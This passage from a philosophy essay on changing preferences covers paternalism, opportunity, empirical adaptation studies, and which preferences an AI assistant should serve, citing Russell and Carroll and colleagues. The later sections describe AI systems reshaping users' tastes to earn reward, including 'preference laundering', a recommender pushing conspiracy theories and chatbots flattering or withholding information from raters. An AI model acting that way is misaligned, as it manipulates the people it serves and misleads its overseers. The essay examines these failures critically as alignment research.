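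Thaler and Sunstein can reply that the landlord has to word the letter somehow, just as a canteen manager has to put some dish at the front and might as well choose a healthy one. The villager also keeps the right to object or sign. This is a good defence of having a default, but it does not show that the landlord knows which default is better for the villager.

Governments could also try to change tastes directly. Otterholt considers this with the formula

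W = I/C,

where W is a person's well-being, I is her income and C is the cost of her tastes. A person with expensive tastes needs more income to reach a given level of well-being. With an income of 42 and taste costs of 6, for example, her well-being is 7. The government could raise it to 10.5 by increasing her income to 63, or by getting her to acquire cheaper tastes, with a cost of 4. Otterholt thinks that cheaper tastes could raise well-being without using more resources, and could help to reduce global poverty.

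Libertarian paternalists would intervene when people fail to choose rationally, but Otterholt considers shaping people's tastes even when they choose rationally. He asks whether rights and autonomy set firm limits on this or can be traded against gains in well-being. The capability approach gives some protection against such shaping, because teaching a woman to be content with less does not make her able to do more. A standard based on informed preferences gives less protection, since someone whose tastes are easily satisfied may know all the facts and reason well.

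In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi does not think his standard allows people to force others to live well. He accepts coercion only if a person's behaviour would do her utterly intolerable damage or seriously harm innocent bystanders. But he generally permits what he calls negative paternalism, which means refusing to support activities one considers to be against a person's interests. For example, one may refuse to buy an alcoholic another drink.

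This distinction is reasonable between friends, but it matters less when a government controls most of what people depend on. If officials believe the villager would be better off in the city, they can stop funding her bus, school and clinic. She might then have little choice but to leave, even though officials would not be forcing her.

Harsanyi's 1977 essay suggests another protection, although he proposed it to limit the demands of morality. He thought people should not always have to do whatever would benefit society most, because free choice has a value of its own. If the best action produces W₁ and another produces W₂, a person may choose the second if

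W₂ + V ≥ W₁,

where V is the value of being free to choose. We could apply this to the villager, with 9 for the city and 7 for the village. If being free to decide is worth at least 2 to her, there is no case for moving her against her will. If it is worth only 1, the sum favours moving her. Someone who believes that she has a right to decide will not want that right to depend on the size of V.

### Valuing the range of choice

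The economist Robert Sugden (2010), in *Opportunity as mutual advantage*, treats people as responsible agents and does not require them to be rational. He defines an opportunity as something a person has the power to bring about if she chooses. He argues that more opportunity is in each person's interest, even if her preferences are inconsistent, because it lets her satisfy whatever preferences she turns out to have.

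This criterion gives the same answer whichever row of the villager's table we use. Suppose she moves to the city and keeps her old house, so that she can live in either place. If the old house burns down, Sugden would count the fire as a loss of opportunity, even though she may never want to go back with her new tastes. This seems right, because her tastes may change again.

It is less clear what he should say if she sells the house and buys a flat in the city. She used to have the house and a rented room, and now she has the flat. Neither range of options includes the other. To decide which is larger, we would have to say how much each option matters, and if we asked her, her answer would depend on her tastes. Counting options would not help either, since ten nearly identical flats do not give her much more choice than one.

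Sugden thinks that measures based on the contents of a person's set of options miss the open-ended side of opportunity. In a city, somebody may start offering a kind of work or entertainment that nobody could have listed in advance. His own conception, based on mutual advantage, does not require a list of options, and he prefers to discuss fair distribution in terms of real income. Real income gives the house and the flat a common measure, but it relies on prices, which depend largely on what other people want.

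Sugden has also accused Sen of allowing paternalism. *Sugden's Critique of the Capability Approach* (Qizilbash, 2011) describes his fear that society or theorists will judge what is best for people and restrict their liberty on that basis. Qizilbash thinks this criticism succeeds on a narrow reading of Sen's approach, but that Sen also rejects the narrow version because it leaves too little room for liberty. The criticism has less force on a broader reading. Nussbaum follows John Stuart Mill in letting people act on whatever desires they have, as long as they do not harm others. On her approach, a government can open a clinic in the village and leave the villager free to ignore it. Qizilbash finds that this partly answers Sugden, though both Sen and Nussbaum recognise that people could apply their ideas illiberally.

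The opportunity criterion has the opposite weakness. Under it, a woman who has learned never to think of leaving her village has as much opportunity as a neighbour who often considers it, provided both can afford to leave. In *A neglected topos in behavioural normative economics*, Dold and Lewis agree with much of Sugden's criticism of behavioural welfare economics but think he should also consider how people make their choices. They argue that people value a sense of agency as well as a range of options. Someone who stays in her village because of the way a letter was worded has not lost any options, but she may feel that she never really decided.

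People may also have good reasons to want fewer options. If the villager leaves her savings with her brother, she gains the option of binding herself and gives up the option of staying in the city. She cannot use Sugden's principle that more opportunity is better to decide which of these options to keep.

### Choosing for somebody else

Suppose the villager has a five-year-old son who is too young to choose where to grow up. She has to choose for him, because if she waits until he is old enough, he will have grown up in the village. She could look for the place that will leave him the most options as an adult. But he may learn to farm in the village and to play in an orchestra in the city, and neither place would teach him everything the other would. Even if one place clearly left him more options, he might be miserable growing up there.

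Opportunity is even less help in the case of Margo, the patient with dementia in Dworkin's example. She cannot weigh her earlier refusal of treatment against her present pleasures, so her doctors cannot respect her freedom by offering her the choice and must decide themselves whether to treat her.

This may not trouble Sugden, whose account of opportunity is meant for responsible people who deal with one another for mutual advantage. But parents, doctors and guardians need some view of what is good for the person in their care. A list of capabilities gives the villager a starting point, because her son will need health, friends and an education wherever he grows up. Asking what he would want if fully informed is less useful, since his informed preferences as an adult will depend partly on which childhood she gives him.

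## Where the views part, and what studies of adaptation show

Even if everyone agreed on how the villager's tastes would develop, some people would tell her to stay and others to go. Their advice also depends on four disputed points that evidence can help with: whether satisfaction under different tastes can be measured in the same unit, whether a preference's origin can discredit it, whether people can foresee their later tastes, and whether tastes mostly shift towards what people already have. Much of the evidence comes from people who became ill or disabled, because they often grow content with circumstances that almost nobody would choose.

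### Does satisfaction share a unit?

Bykvist, Harsanyi and Pettigrew need a common scale to compare the villager's 7 with her 9. So does the utilitarian who prefers Elster's pre-industrial society by 10 to 7. Von Weizsäcker does not, and neither does an adviser who judges by the tastes held at a single time.

Health researchers have the same problem when patients and healthy people value an illness. They often use the time trade-off, in which people say how much of their remaining life they would give up for full health. Someone who would accept 8 healthy years in place of 10 years with an illness gives the illness a value of 0.8. In *Patient and general population values for luminal and perianal fistulising Crohn’s disease*, about 200 people with Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the bowel, and 221 members of the public valued the same four descriptions of the disease. Two of the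 descriptions included fistulas, abnormal channels that open near the anus.

| | Patients | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Mild disease | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Mild disease with fistulas | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Severe disease | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Severe disease with fistulas | 0.69 | 0.59 |

Patients and the public agree about mild disease, but patients give severe disease higher values, by about 0.3 of a standard deviation. This does not show that patients are more satisfied with their lives, because the method sets full health at 1 and death at 0 for everyone. It measures only how much an illness takes away from a person's own healthy life, and cannot detect whether a healthy year is worth more to one person than to another. Also, 30 per cent of patients would give up no time to avoid severe disease without fistulas, compared with 10 per cent of the public. Some of these respondents may have been unwilling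 to shorten their lives for any reason.

Patients do not always value life with their condition more highly than outsiders do. Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues (2005), in *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy*, found that people in pain valued life with pain less than other people did. The researchers had expected this because pain has no clear outward sign, so outsiders can easily underestimate it.

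Researchers can also ask people to rate their quality of life from 0 to 100, but a 70 may not mean the same thing to everyone. *It must be awful for them* reports that raters' own health affects how they distinguish milder conditions from more severe ones. A patient's high rating could reflect a better life than outsiders imagine, a different use of the scale, or lower hopes.

Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, review several attempts to separate these explanations. In one, researchers telephoned people with Parkinson's disease and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. They told half that the call came from their clinic, and the other half that it came from university researchers surveying the area. Both groups reported similar satisfaction, so patients were probably not exaggerating their satisfaction for their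 doctors. In another study, kidney patients on dialysis and healthy people carried hand-held computers that beeped at random times for a week, prompting them to record their mood. The two groups' moods differed only slightly.

A third study tested directly whether patients use the scale differently from healthy people. People with diabetes or emphysema, and people with neither, rated one of these illnesses along with 26 other circumstances, including dandruff, a long commute, an unpleasant boss and quadriplegia. Patients rated their own illness higher than healthy people did, but used the scale in much the same way for everything else. They also ranked their illness as less severe relative to the other circumstances, a difference that a general habit of giving higher numbers would not explain.

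This is good evidence that patients and healthy people really see these illnesses differently. However, it doesn't give the two groups a shared unit of satisfaction, because they could agree on all 26 circumstances even if one group got twice as much satisfaction from each. The study can rule out some distortions, but comparing the groups' satisfaction still requires assuming that it is comparable. Some patients may also have changed their ranking because they learned what the illness is like, which would be a preference update.

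Panel studies question the same people year after year, so researchers can compare patients with their earlier selves rather than with strangers. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Study Reports on the State of Human Happiness*, the psychologist Richard Lucas found that people's life satisfaction returns to its earlier level within a couple of years of marrying and about seven years after losing a spouse. After divorce, unemployment or disability, on average, it does not return completely. In *Does Happiness Adapt?*, Oswald and Powdthavee (2007) compared disabled people's mental well-being with their own well-being at other times. They estimated that people recover about 30 to 50 per cent of the initial loss, depending on the severity of the disability, though they call these figures illustrative. At those rates, someone whose score fell by 1 point when she became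 disabled would eventually still be 0.5 to 0.7 points below her old level.

People seem to adapt to disability considerably but not completely. Panel data deserve more weight than comparisons between patients and healthy people, because the two groups may have differed before anyone fell ill. But a person can change how she uses the satisfaction scale, so even a complete recovery in her score would not prove that she was as satisfied as before.

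Even if happiness could be measured on a common scale, that scale would not measure preferences. Loewenstein and Ubel asked people with a colostomy, an operation that diverts the bowel to an opening in the abdomen, to imagine that they had 120 months to live. The median patient would give up 18 of those months to have normal bowel function, which values a month with a colostomy at 0.85 (102/120) of a month without one. Yet these patients' moods were similar to other people's. Judged by happiness, the colostomy does them very little harm, but they would give up 15 per cent of their remaining lives to be without it.

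People also care about more than how long each mood lasts. In a study that Loewenstein and Ubel describe, participants compared patients who all died after a month in intensive care, some with less pain, more control over their surroundings, a part in treatment decisions and better support for their families. The median participant would give up 8.3 months of healthy life for all four improvements, which would last only 30 days. These were hypothetical choices, and dying patients might choose differently. Still, many people do not judge their own lives by how long each state lasts, which matters for any view that weights past and future selves by duration.

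### Can a preference's origin discredit it?

Elster, Colburn, Nussbaum and Khader all think that how a preference formed can be a reason to discount it. Bykvist and von Weizsäcker count a taste whatever caused it, and Pettigrew's weighted sum can do the same. No experiment can decide whether a preference's origins matter to welfare, since people could agree about what caused every preference and still disagree about whether the cause matters. But research can show whether contentment has the kind of cause Elster suspects.

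Elster's fox gives up wanting the grapes because he is sure he cannot have them. In *Happily Hopeless*, Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues studied something similar in 71 patients who had just had a colostomy or a similar operation. The operation was reversible for 41 of them and permanent for the other 30. The researchers asked the patients about their quality of life one week, one month and six months after they left hospital.

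| | Permanent | Reversible |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction (1–7), first week | 4.06 | 4.44 |
| Life satisfaction, six months | 4.52 | 3.95 |
| Quality of life (0–10), first week | 5.57 | 5.80 |
| Quality of life, six months | 6.89 | 5.29 |

Patients with a permanent opening became more satisfied, by 0.32 of a standard deviation on the first measure and 0.62 on the second. Patients who could hope for a reversal did not adapt, and their scores fell slightly, though not by enough to rule out chance. Both groups reported similar symptoms. Smith and colleagues suggest that people may put off the painful work of accepting a loss while it might still be reversed, or may keep comparing the present with the better future they expect.

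The study was small, and only 33 patients answered for both the first week and the sixth month. The researchers also did not assign patients to the two groups at random, although anatomy mostly determines who can have a reversal. If the result holds, it supports Elster's suspicion that people can become content because they have stopped expecting anything better.

Unlike the fox, the colostomy patients in Loewenstein and Ubel's study had become content but still wanted what they had lost. When people lower their hopes in this way, measures of happiness can mislead more than measures of preferences. Measuring preferences may not help, though, when a person has never known anything else. A villager who grew up believing that she could never leave may not be unhappy or want anything she lacks.

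Elster's test for telling learning from adaptation asks whether a new preference survives a return to the old situation. Studies of colostomy patients also allow a rough version of this test, because some patients later have the operation reversed. For *Misremembering colostomies?*, Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006) surveyed 195 patients, 100 of whom had since had a reversal, and 567 members of the public. Former patients valued life with a colostomy much lower than current patients did, and about as low as the public did. *Systematic review of health state utility values for economic evaluation* reports a gap of 0.20 between former and current patients in one comparison of people treated for colorectal cancer. With ten years to live, former patients would therefore give up two more years than current patients would to avoid a colostomy.

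By Elster's test, the current patients seem to have adapted rather than learned, because the higher value disappears once people have recovered. But Smith and colleagues suggest that former patients may not remember their lives accurately, and may instead be applying a theory about how a colostomy must have affected them. Because people can forget what they have learned, a preference could fail Elster's test even if it came from learning. The survey also compared different people at one time, so it did not show anyone's valuation changing.

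*Measuring Health-State Utility via Cured Patients* considers using former patients' valuations to set priorities in health care. Former patients have experienced both illness and health, which is a reason to consult them, but they now judge from a healthy life. Living in both places would not make the villager neutral between them either. If she moves to the city and later returns, her village tastes may come back as her memory of the city fades.

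### Can people foresee their later tastes?

Anyone who decides by later tastes has to predict them, and so does anyone who uses Harsanyi's method, Pettigrew's sum or Strotz's consistent planning. Forecasts matter less to someone who follows her present wants, and von Weizsäcker's improvement paths require no forecasts.

Healthy people seem to overestimate how unhappy illness would make them, partly because they forget how feelings fade. Loewenstein and Ubel describe an exercise in which people recalled good and bad events from their own lives and considered whether their feelings about those events had weakened over time. Afterwards, they rated life with paraplegia or an amputated leg higher.

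The researchers then tested whether this would change people's choices. They randomly gave some participants the exercise, then asked everyone how many years of life they would give up, or how large a risk of death they would accept, to avoid paraplegia, a colostomy, an amputation or chronic pain. The exercise made no significant difference to either answer for any of the four conditions. So a better forecast of happiness may not bring the villager's present tastes closer to her later ones. But these participants were only imagining the conditions, and some people in the first study may have raised their ratings because they sensed from the exercise that they were expected to.

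Many forecasting studies also miss the important period soon after an adversity begins, when people have some experience of the condition but have not yet adapted to it. Peeters, Smith and colleagues (2011) point out in *After Adversity Strikes* that earlier researchers had not collected people's forecasts at this stage.

The best-known evidence on how people predict their own tastes is a 2013 paper by Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, who studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. People of all ages reported that their personalities, values and preferences had changed a lot in the past decade, but expected relatively little change in the next. The researchers called this the end of history illusion. It suggests that the villager may underestimate how much she will change in ten years, wherever she lives.

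One weakness is that the gap could come from exaggerated memories of change rather than poor forecasts, and another is that people may be right to expect less change than they remember. *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits* examined this in people aged 18 to 40. Participants thought they had become more open and extraverted over the past ten years, but did not expect either trait to change in the next ten. This roughly matches an earlier meta-analysis, in which openness rose until adolescence and then stayed level until old age. A young adult who expects to change less in the next decade than she did in the last may therefore simply know how people usually develop.

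Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, asked 887 Americans how much 25 characteristics change, on average, between the ages of 15 and 90. Respondents thought personality traits changed less than almost anything else on the list. The researchers estimated the actual changes from eight panels covering 166,971 people in four countries. Over that age range, average extraversion fell by 0.78 of a standard deviation and openness by 0.54, while life satisfaction fell by 0.51. Respondents did not seem to underestimate change in most other characteristics in the same way.

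These results do not confirm the end of history illusion, because participants judged how people in general change, not how they themselves would. They also do not refute *Normative based beliefs*. A fall of 0.78 over 75 years is only about 0.1 per decade, so someone who expects no change in ten years is nearly right about the average. But an average can stay the same while individuals change in opposite directions, as when half the people in a panel come to prefer cities and half come to prefer villages. The villager needs to know how her own preferences will change, and she cannot learn that from these averages.

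Studies of treatment wishes follow individual preferences more directly. In *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025) reviewed 25 studies with 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, at least half the patients changed their minds at least once, for example about resuscitation, where they wanted to die, or whether comfort mattered more than a longer life. Earlier reviews found these wishes fairly stable, but they relied on studies that asked patients only twice, within a short time.

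Among the 15 better studies, each additional round of questions raised the share of patients who changed their minds by about 7 percentage points. The length of the study made no difference. This pattern could come partly from unreliable answers. Suppose a patient's real view never changes, but on any occasion she has a 10 per cent chance of giving the opposite answer to a yes-or-no question. The probability that n answers include at least one change is

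1 − (0.9ⁿ + 0.1ⁿ),

which is 18 per cent for two answers and 41 per cent for five. But real wishes can also fluctuate quickly. Murali and colleagues mention a study that asked terminally ill patients about their will to live every 12 hours and found that it varied with their health and mood.

Their review also gives reasons to doubt that all of these are strictly changes in preference. In several studies, patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to change their wishes. A patient who gives up on aggressive treatment after learning that it cannot cure her may still have the same goals. The regression covered only 15 studies, and Murali and colleagues treat its results as exploratory. Some of the studies counted the wishes of patients who dropped out as stable, which would make wishes look steadier than they were.

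Some wishes seem to last longer than others. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks, and 33 of 54 rated the importance of extending life the same way each time. At least 80 per cent gave consistent ratings to each of five other aims, including comfort, independence and staying out of hospital. Someone writing an advance directive might therefore do better to record what she cares about than to list treatments. However, Murali and colleagues found no difference in stability between broad goals and specific treatment wishes. *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time* also reviews research mostly on white people living at home in North America or Europe, so the results may not hold for other groups.

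When a person's wishes are unstable, a directive is more likely to record a passing mood, especially if nobody asked again. This alone does not refute Dworkin's case for obeying a directive, since he already lets a competent person revoke it. The villager would be sensible to ask herself several times whether she wants to sell her house before she does so.

### Do tastes shift towards what people have?

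Von Weizsäcker's ranking depends on tastes being adaptive in his sense, so that people do not turn against changes they wanted. Elster's argument depends on people resigning themselves often enough to make their satisfaction misleading. If tastes did not adapt to people's situations in either of these ways, the ranking would lose its basis and Elster's concern would be weaker.

Von Weizsäcker relies on the endowment effect. In the experiment he describes, a researcher gives coffee mugs to 50 of 100 students, then asks the owners how much they would sell for and the others how much they would pay. On average, the owners ask substantially more than the others offer. Because the owners were chosen at random, the difference must come from owning a mug. Suppose a student would pay up to €3 for a mug but, once she owned it, would not sell it for less than €5. If she buys it for €3, she will not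 want to undo the purchase at that price, as von Weizsäcker's hypothesis predicts.

But the students had owned their mugs only briefly, so the effect is weak evidence about tastes that form over years. It is also unclear whether the owners came to like the mugs more or merely disliked giving something up. Loewenstein and Ubel list such loss aversion among the findings that one could see as obstacles to people's pursuit of their own interests. If loss aversion explains the effect and is such an obstacle, von Weizsäcker may be basing a measure of welfare on a mistake. If the owners came to like their mugs more, the effect is a small example of the preference change his theory describes.

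His evidence about status quo bias, the tendency to stick with existing arrangements, is weaker. He calls voters' attachment to their own country's health system a clear demonstration of adaptive preferences, but he cites no poll. Even if he is right about how people would vote, they may vote that way to avoid the cost and risk of a change. Loewenstein and Ubel report stronger evidence of the bias itself. When employers or American states set different default options for insurance or retirement saving, people end up with very different arrangements. But a new employee who accepts the default has not yet lived with it, so her acceptance cannot show that her tastes have adapted to it.

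The colostomy studies fit von Weizsäcker's definition better. Current patients would give up part of their lives to regain normal bowel function, and former patients would give up even more. A patient who wanted this change seems to want it at least as much once she has got used to it. The low satisfaction that Lucas found after divorce and unemployment does not count against the hypothesis, because the definition concerns what people prefer, not how happy they are. A woman can be less happy after a divorce and still not want to remarry her former husband.

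Yet in the colostomy studies, everyone prefers normal bowel function, whichever state they are used to, and people disagree only about how much it is worth. The villager's case is different because the two sets of tastes in the table rank the places in opposite orders. Studies in which everyone prefers the same state cannot show how common such reversals are.

A closer test would follow people who chose a change and ask whether they would go back. *Long-Term Followup of Patients with Active J-Reservoirs after Restorative Proctocolectomy* nearly does this. Its patients had lived with an ileostomy, which diverts the small bowel to an opening in the abdomen, before surgeons replaced it with an internal pouch. Of 96 patients, 83 said life was better with the pouch and nine said it was worse. Only one often wanted the ileostomy back.

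This is what von Weizsäcker would expect for most of the patients. The other nine may have had tastes that turned against a change they had wanted, but some may just have had a bad result. Twelve patients found life with the pouch worse than they had expected, mostly because of pain and frequent trips to the toilet. If they had known about these problems in advance, some might have refused the operation, given their tastes at the time.

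## Which of a person's preferences an AI system should serve

Suppose the villager asks an AI assistant to help her plan the next few years. It finds flats and jobs for her, and she usually follows its advice. Her tastes may change during those years, and the advice will affect how they change, so designers who want the assistant to serve her preferences have to decide which ones. The computer scientist Stuart Russell discusses this problem in *Human Compatible* (2019), a book about keeping AI under human control, and refers readers to Harsanyi's 1953 article on variable tastes.

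### Machines that learn what people want

Engineers usually give a machine a fixed objective and let it find the best way to achieve it. Russell thinks this is dangerous, because people can rarely state their objectives completely and correctly. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he proposes three principles instead. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible. It is uncertain at first about what those preferences are. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. Such a machine has a reason to ask before acting and to let people switch it off, because they may know something about their preferences that the machine hasn't learned.

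This works well when someone is merely learning what she likes. Russell avoided trying durian before his book came out so that he could honestly say he didn't know whether he would enjoy it. A machine might find out from a person's genes that she would hate the fruit, or tell her tactfully that she keeps avoiding a food she would love. Either way, it would be serving preferences she already has.

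Russell finds preference change harder, for two reasons. First, it is unclear whether the preferences a person has when she decides should prevail, or those she will have during and after the events that follow. Second, there seems to be no rational basis for changing one's preferences on purpose. Someone who prefers A to B has an apparent reason to refuse an experience that will make her prefer B, because she would then choose the option she now likes less. The villager could refuse to move for the same reason.

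Under Russell's principles, machines should serve the current preferences of living people, which means judging by present tastes. Even to follow this rule, an AI system would have to recognise when someone's preferences had really changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) describes people who considered fewer features of each case in later sessions of a study of moral decisions. An AI system should ignore this change if they were tired, but follow it if they had worked out what mattered to them.

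### Why a machine might change what people want

A machine could have an incentive to change people's preferences because some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. Russell's example is software that selects social media posts to get as many clicks as possible. It can do this by finding posts that people like, or by changing people so that their clicks are easier to predict. The objective counts only the clicks, not how the software got them. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for when a system appears to serve a user's wishes but has shaped them to suit its own objectives.

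Russell thinks it is impossible to ban machines from changing human preferences altogether, because even a useful household robot would probably change what its owner wants. He suggests that machines instead learn people's meta-preferences about which processes of change are acceptable.

Russell means preferences about the processes that change a person's preferences, rather than about the preferences that result. If someone says she would like to want less cake, Russell thinks she already prefers a future with less cake and only needs help acting on that preference. But she may also think that travelling widely, joining a lively intellectual community or spending time alone thinking about her life would improve her preferences. Russell calls such processes preference-neutral, because she does not expect them to change her preferences in any particular direction. Some neutral processes, such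 as hitting oneself on the head, are still undesirable because few people expect them to improve their preferences.

If the villager knows that moving to the city would give her city tastes, the move is not preference-neutral. The assistant could suggest that she spend a few months in each of several places, which might be preference-neutral, and leave her to draw her own conclusions.

But whether a process is neutral depends on who is predicting its effects. The assistant may have records of thousands of people who made a similar tour, 95 per cent of whom settled in a city. The tour would then seem neutral to her, but the assistant could use it to steer her. I think a process should count as neutral only if the person knows what the machine can predict about it. This would rule out some processes that Russell might want to allow, because a good enough forecaster would find few of them neutral.

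Meta-preferences can also change. Once the villager has settled in the city, she may approve of being exposed to new things and see her old caution as narrow-minded. If she and the assistant then disagree with her earlier self about which processes were acceptable, they must again decide whose judgement should count.

Rohin Shah, who reviewed the book in his Alignment Newsletter, agrees that learning meta-preferences could solve the problem of changing preferences. But he thinks it would be extremely hard to build a fully correct model of how people's behaviour reflects their preferences. Errors may be tolerable if people can switch the machine off and correct it, though he is not sure this is enough. Meta-preferences are probably even harder to learn from behaviour, because people choose what to eat every day but rarely choose how their tastes will develop.

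### Letting later generations decide

The same question arises between generations. Russell imagines people in 2019 who build machines that will always respect the preferences of 2019, because they expect the people of 2099 to be shallow. He compares this to writing a constitution that nobody may amend. He thinks the people of 2099 should be able to override the earlier preferences if they decide to after proper deliberation, since they and their descendants have to live with the consequences.

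This is a good reason to leave decisions open, and it resembles the case for letting the villager's later self judge the life she will mostly live. The reason is weaker if the machines helped shape the people of 2099, who might then override the earlier preferences because the machines had made other preferences easier to satisfy. Russell requires suitable deliberation, but the machines may influence that deliberation too. He also advises extreme caution about deliberately engineering preferences on a large scale, even to make people more altruistic.

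### A model of changing rewards

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote, Russell and colleagues (2024) gave the problem a mathematical form. In their opening example, Alice tells her AI assistant, for health reasons, to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, but later tells it to forget this and order fast food. Her first order resembles Ulysses' order to his crew, except that nothing suggests Alice has lost her judgement when she reverses it. Carroll and colleagues add that if engineers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, it might learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. She would end up truly satisfied, though the Alice who gave the first order might be horrified.

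Computer scientists often describe a decision problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of possible situations (called states), a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function. The system looks for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected total reward.

Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. If the current state is s and the system takes action a, the model gives the probability

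T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

that the next state will be s′ and the person's cognitive state θ′. The system's actions can thus change both her situation and how she evaluates it.

They call a problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. In one of their examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob never wants to see them now, but he would always want to see them if he came to believe them. The villager's problem is ambiguous in the same way.

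We cannot tell from the numbers alone which influence is legitimate. As the story stands, it seems obvious that the system should leave Bob alone, but Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers could fit a story in which the influence seems welcome, such as one where Bob dislikes opera and would come to love it. Elster similarly argued that we cannot judge satisfaction without knowing how people came to have their wants.

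### Four years in the village or the city

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, which differ in which reward function an AI system should maximise. We can apply them to the villager by assuming the assistant plans over four years. If it does nothing, she stays and keeps her village tastes. If it persuades her to move, she has village tastes for her first year in the city and city tastes after that.

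| What the assistant maximises | Tastes it uses | Staying | Moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those she has each year | 28 | 30 |
| Final reward | Those she ends up with | 28 | 36 |
| Initial reward | Those she starts with | 28 | 12 |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the assistant | 28 | 12 |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those she has each year, which must develop as they would have without the assistant | 28 | Ruled out |
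| Myopic reward | Those she has now, for one year at a time | 7 | 3 |
| Privileged reward | One set chosen as correct: village tastes, or city tastes | 28, or 16 | 12, or 36 |
| ParetoUD | Every set she could have | 28 and 16 | 12 and 36, so ruled out |

Under real-time reward, she gets 4 × 7 = 28 if she stays and 3 + 3 × 9 = 30 if she moves. This resembles Bykvist's idea of judging each life by the attitude she has while living it, but it also counts the bad first year. The weakness of real-time reward is that an assistant can get more of it by changing her. Over h years, moving gives 3 + 9(h − 1) = 9h − 6 and staying gives 7h, so moving gives more once h is above three. Carroll and colleagues prove a similar result for a person who has two possible sets of tastes and can never return to the first. If the change would raise the average reward in the long run, a system with a long enough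 horizon will always cause it. They think that systems that recommend videos or posts and learn from clicks come closest to this objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at the time.

Final reward relies on the idea that people judge best in retrospect. It gives an assistant even more freedom to influence people, because their earlier objections are ignored. The assistant would move the villager even for a single year, since that year is worth 9 by her tastes at the end of it, but 3 by her tastes during it. Judging by the later self's tastes also favours the drug that would make her love a prison cell. Many companies train chatbots by asking people to compare finished answers and rewarding the kind they prefer. Carroll and colleagues see this as similar to final reward, because a chatbot can win the comparison by flattering the judges or hiding information from them.

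Maximising initial reward can lock people into the preferences they start with, although it may look safer because the assistant gains nothing by giving them tastes that are easier to satisfy. If the villager had begun with city tastes, the assistant would value four years in the city at 36 and four years in the village at 16, and would keep doing so even if she later came to love the village. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, the assistant will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he stops believing them, it will try to convert him back. Retraining the assistant on his new preferences may not help, because by then he may only repeat what it has taught him.

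Initial reward can also favour changing a person's tastes. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case of Parfit's in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial ambition will make him a poet and keep him one, however unhappy he is. The villager's plan to earn money in the city and repair her house is a milder example. An assistant that served the tastes she had in the village would send her away and then bring her home against her new wishes.

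Natural shifts reward is meant to avoid this lock-in by using the tastes she would have developed if the assistant had never existed. If she would have stayed in the village, it gives the same answer as initial reward. Suppose instead that she would have moved to the city anyway. The assistant then uses village tastes for the first year and city tastes for the rest. Staying is worth 7 + 3 × 4 = 19 and moving at once is worth 3 + 3 × 9 = 30. But keeping her in the village for a year and then moving her appears to be worth 7 + 3 × 9 = 34, so the assistant will prefer to delay the move. This overvalues the delay, because the rule scores her second year at 9 using the city tastes she would have had without the assistant, when she would actually start that year with village tastes and get only 3 from it.

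Constrained real-time reward requires her actual tastes to develop just as they would have without the assistant. The assistant may not move her to the city if she would otherwise have stayed in the village, however much she would enjoy the city, and it may not keep her in the village if she would otherwise have moved. Carroll and colleagues find that in most of their examples this requirement leaves the system nothing useful to do. The requirement also prevents a tutor or therapist from helping people change in ways they would welcome.

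Myopic reward makes the assistant ignore everything beyond the current step. With a step of one year, it compares 7 with 3 and leaves her in the village. A short horizon rules out influence that takes a long time to carry out or to earn reward. But some influence earns reward immediately, as when a misleading headline attracts a click now and makes readers trust the website less later. Only a system with a longer horizon would take that loss of trust into account, which is one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. A myopic assistant is also less useful, because it cannot help anyone save for a house.

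Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability"), permits a policy only if every set of tastes the person could have ranks it at least as high as doing nothing. Among the permitted policies, the assistant picks one that it cannot improve by one set of tastes without making it worse by another. Moving the villager fails the test because, by her village tastes, it lowers the total from 28 to 12. Persuading a doctor to visit the village would pass if it made each year there worth 1 more by both sets of tastes, because the totals would rise from 28 to 32 and from 16 to 20.

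This is much like accepting a comparison only if all of Adler's sympathetic observers agree on it. Both approaches have the advantage that nobody has to compare satisfaction under different tastes. If we double the village row, moving still fails the test, but real-time reward would favour staying instead, because staying would be worth 56 and moving only 6 + 27 = 33. A designer who adds up rewards while tastes change has therefore assumed that satisfaction can be compared across tastes, perhaps without noticing.

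One drawback of ParetoUD is that it favours whatever would happen without the system. If the villager were about to leave for the city anyway, an assistant could not talk her out of it, because staying would be worse by the tastes she would have in the city. Another is that tastes she would never acquire under either option being compared can still block a policy. This conflicts with Bykvist's argument that it doesn't matter how she would have felt about a life she never led. Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction may often be the only policy that passes, and suggest asking in such cases whether to build the system at all.

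They conclude that designers must either be very cautious or decide which kinds of influence are acceptable, and that there may be no definitive answer to which policy is best. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people can, without a theory of how to do it, help friends whose preferences change, and an AI system might learn to make similarly acceptable compromises.

### What people would want if they had grown wiser

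Privileged reward is the only one of the eight that lets a designer settle the dispute from outside, by naming one reward function as correct. Carroll and colleagues give the example of coherent extrapolated volition, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. An AI system would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and had grown up further together. It would then act on these wishes where they agreed.

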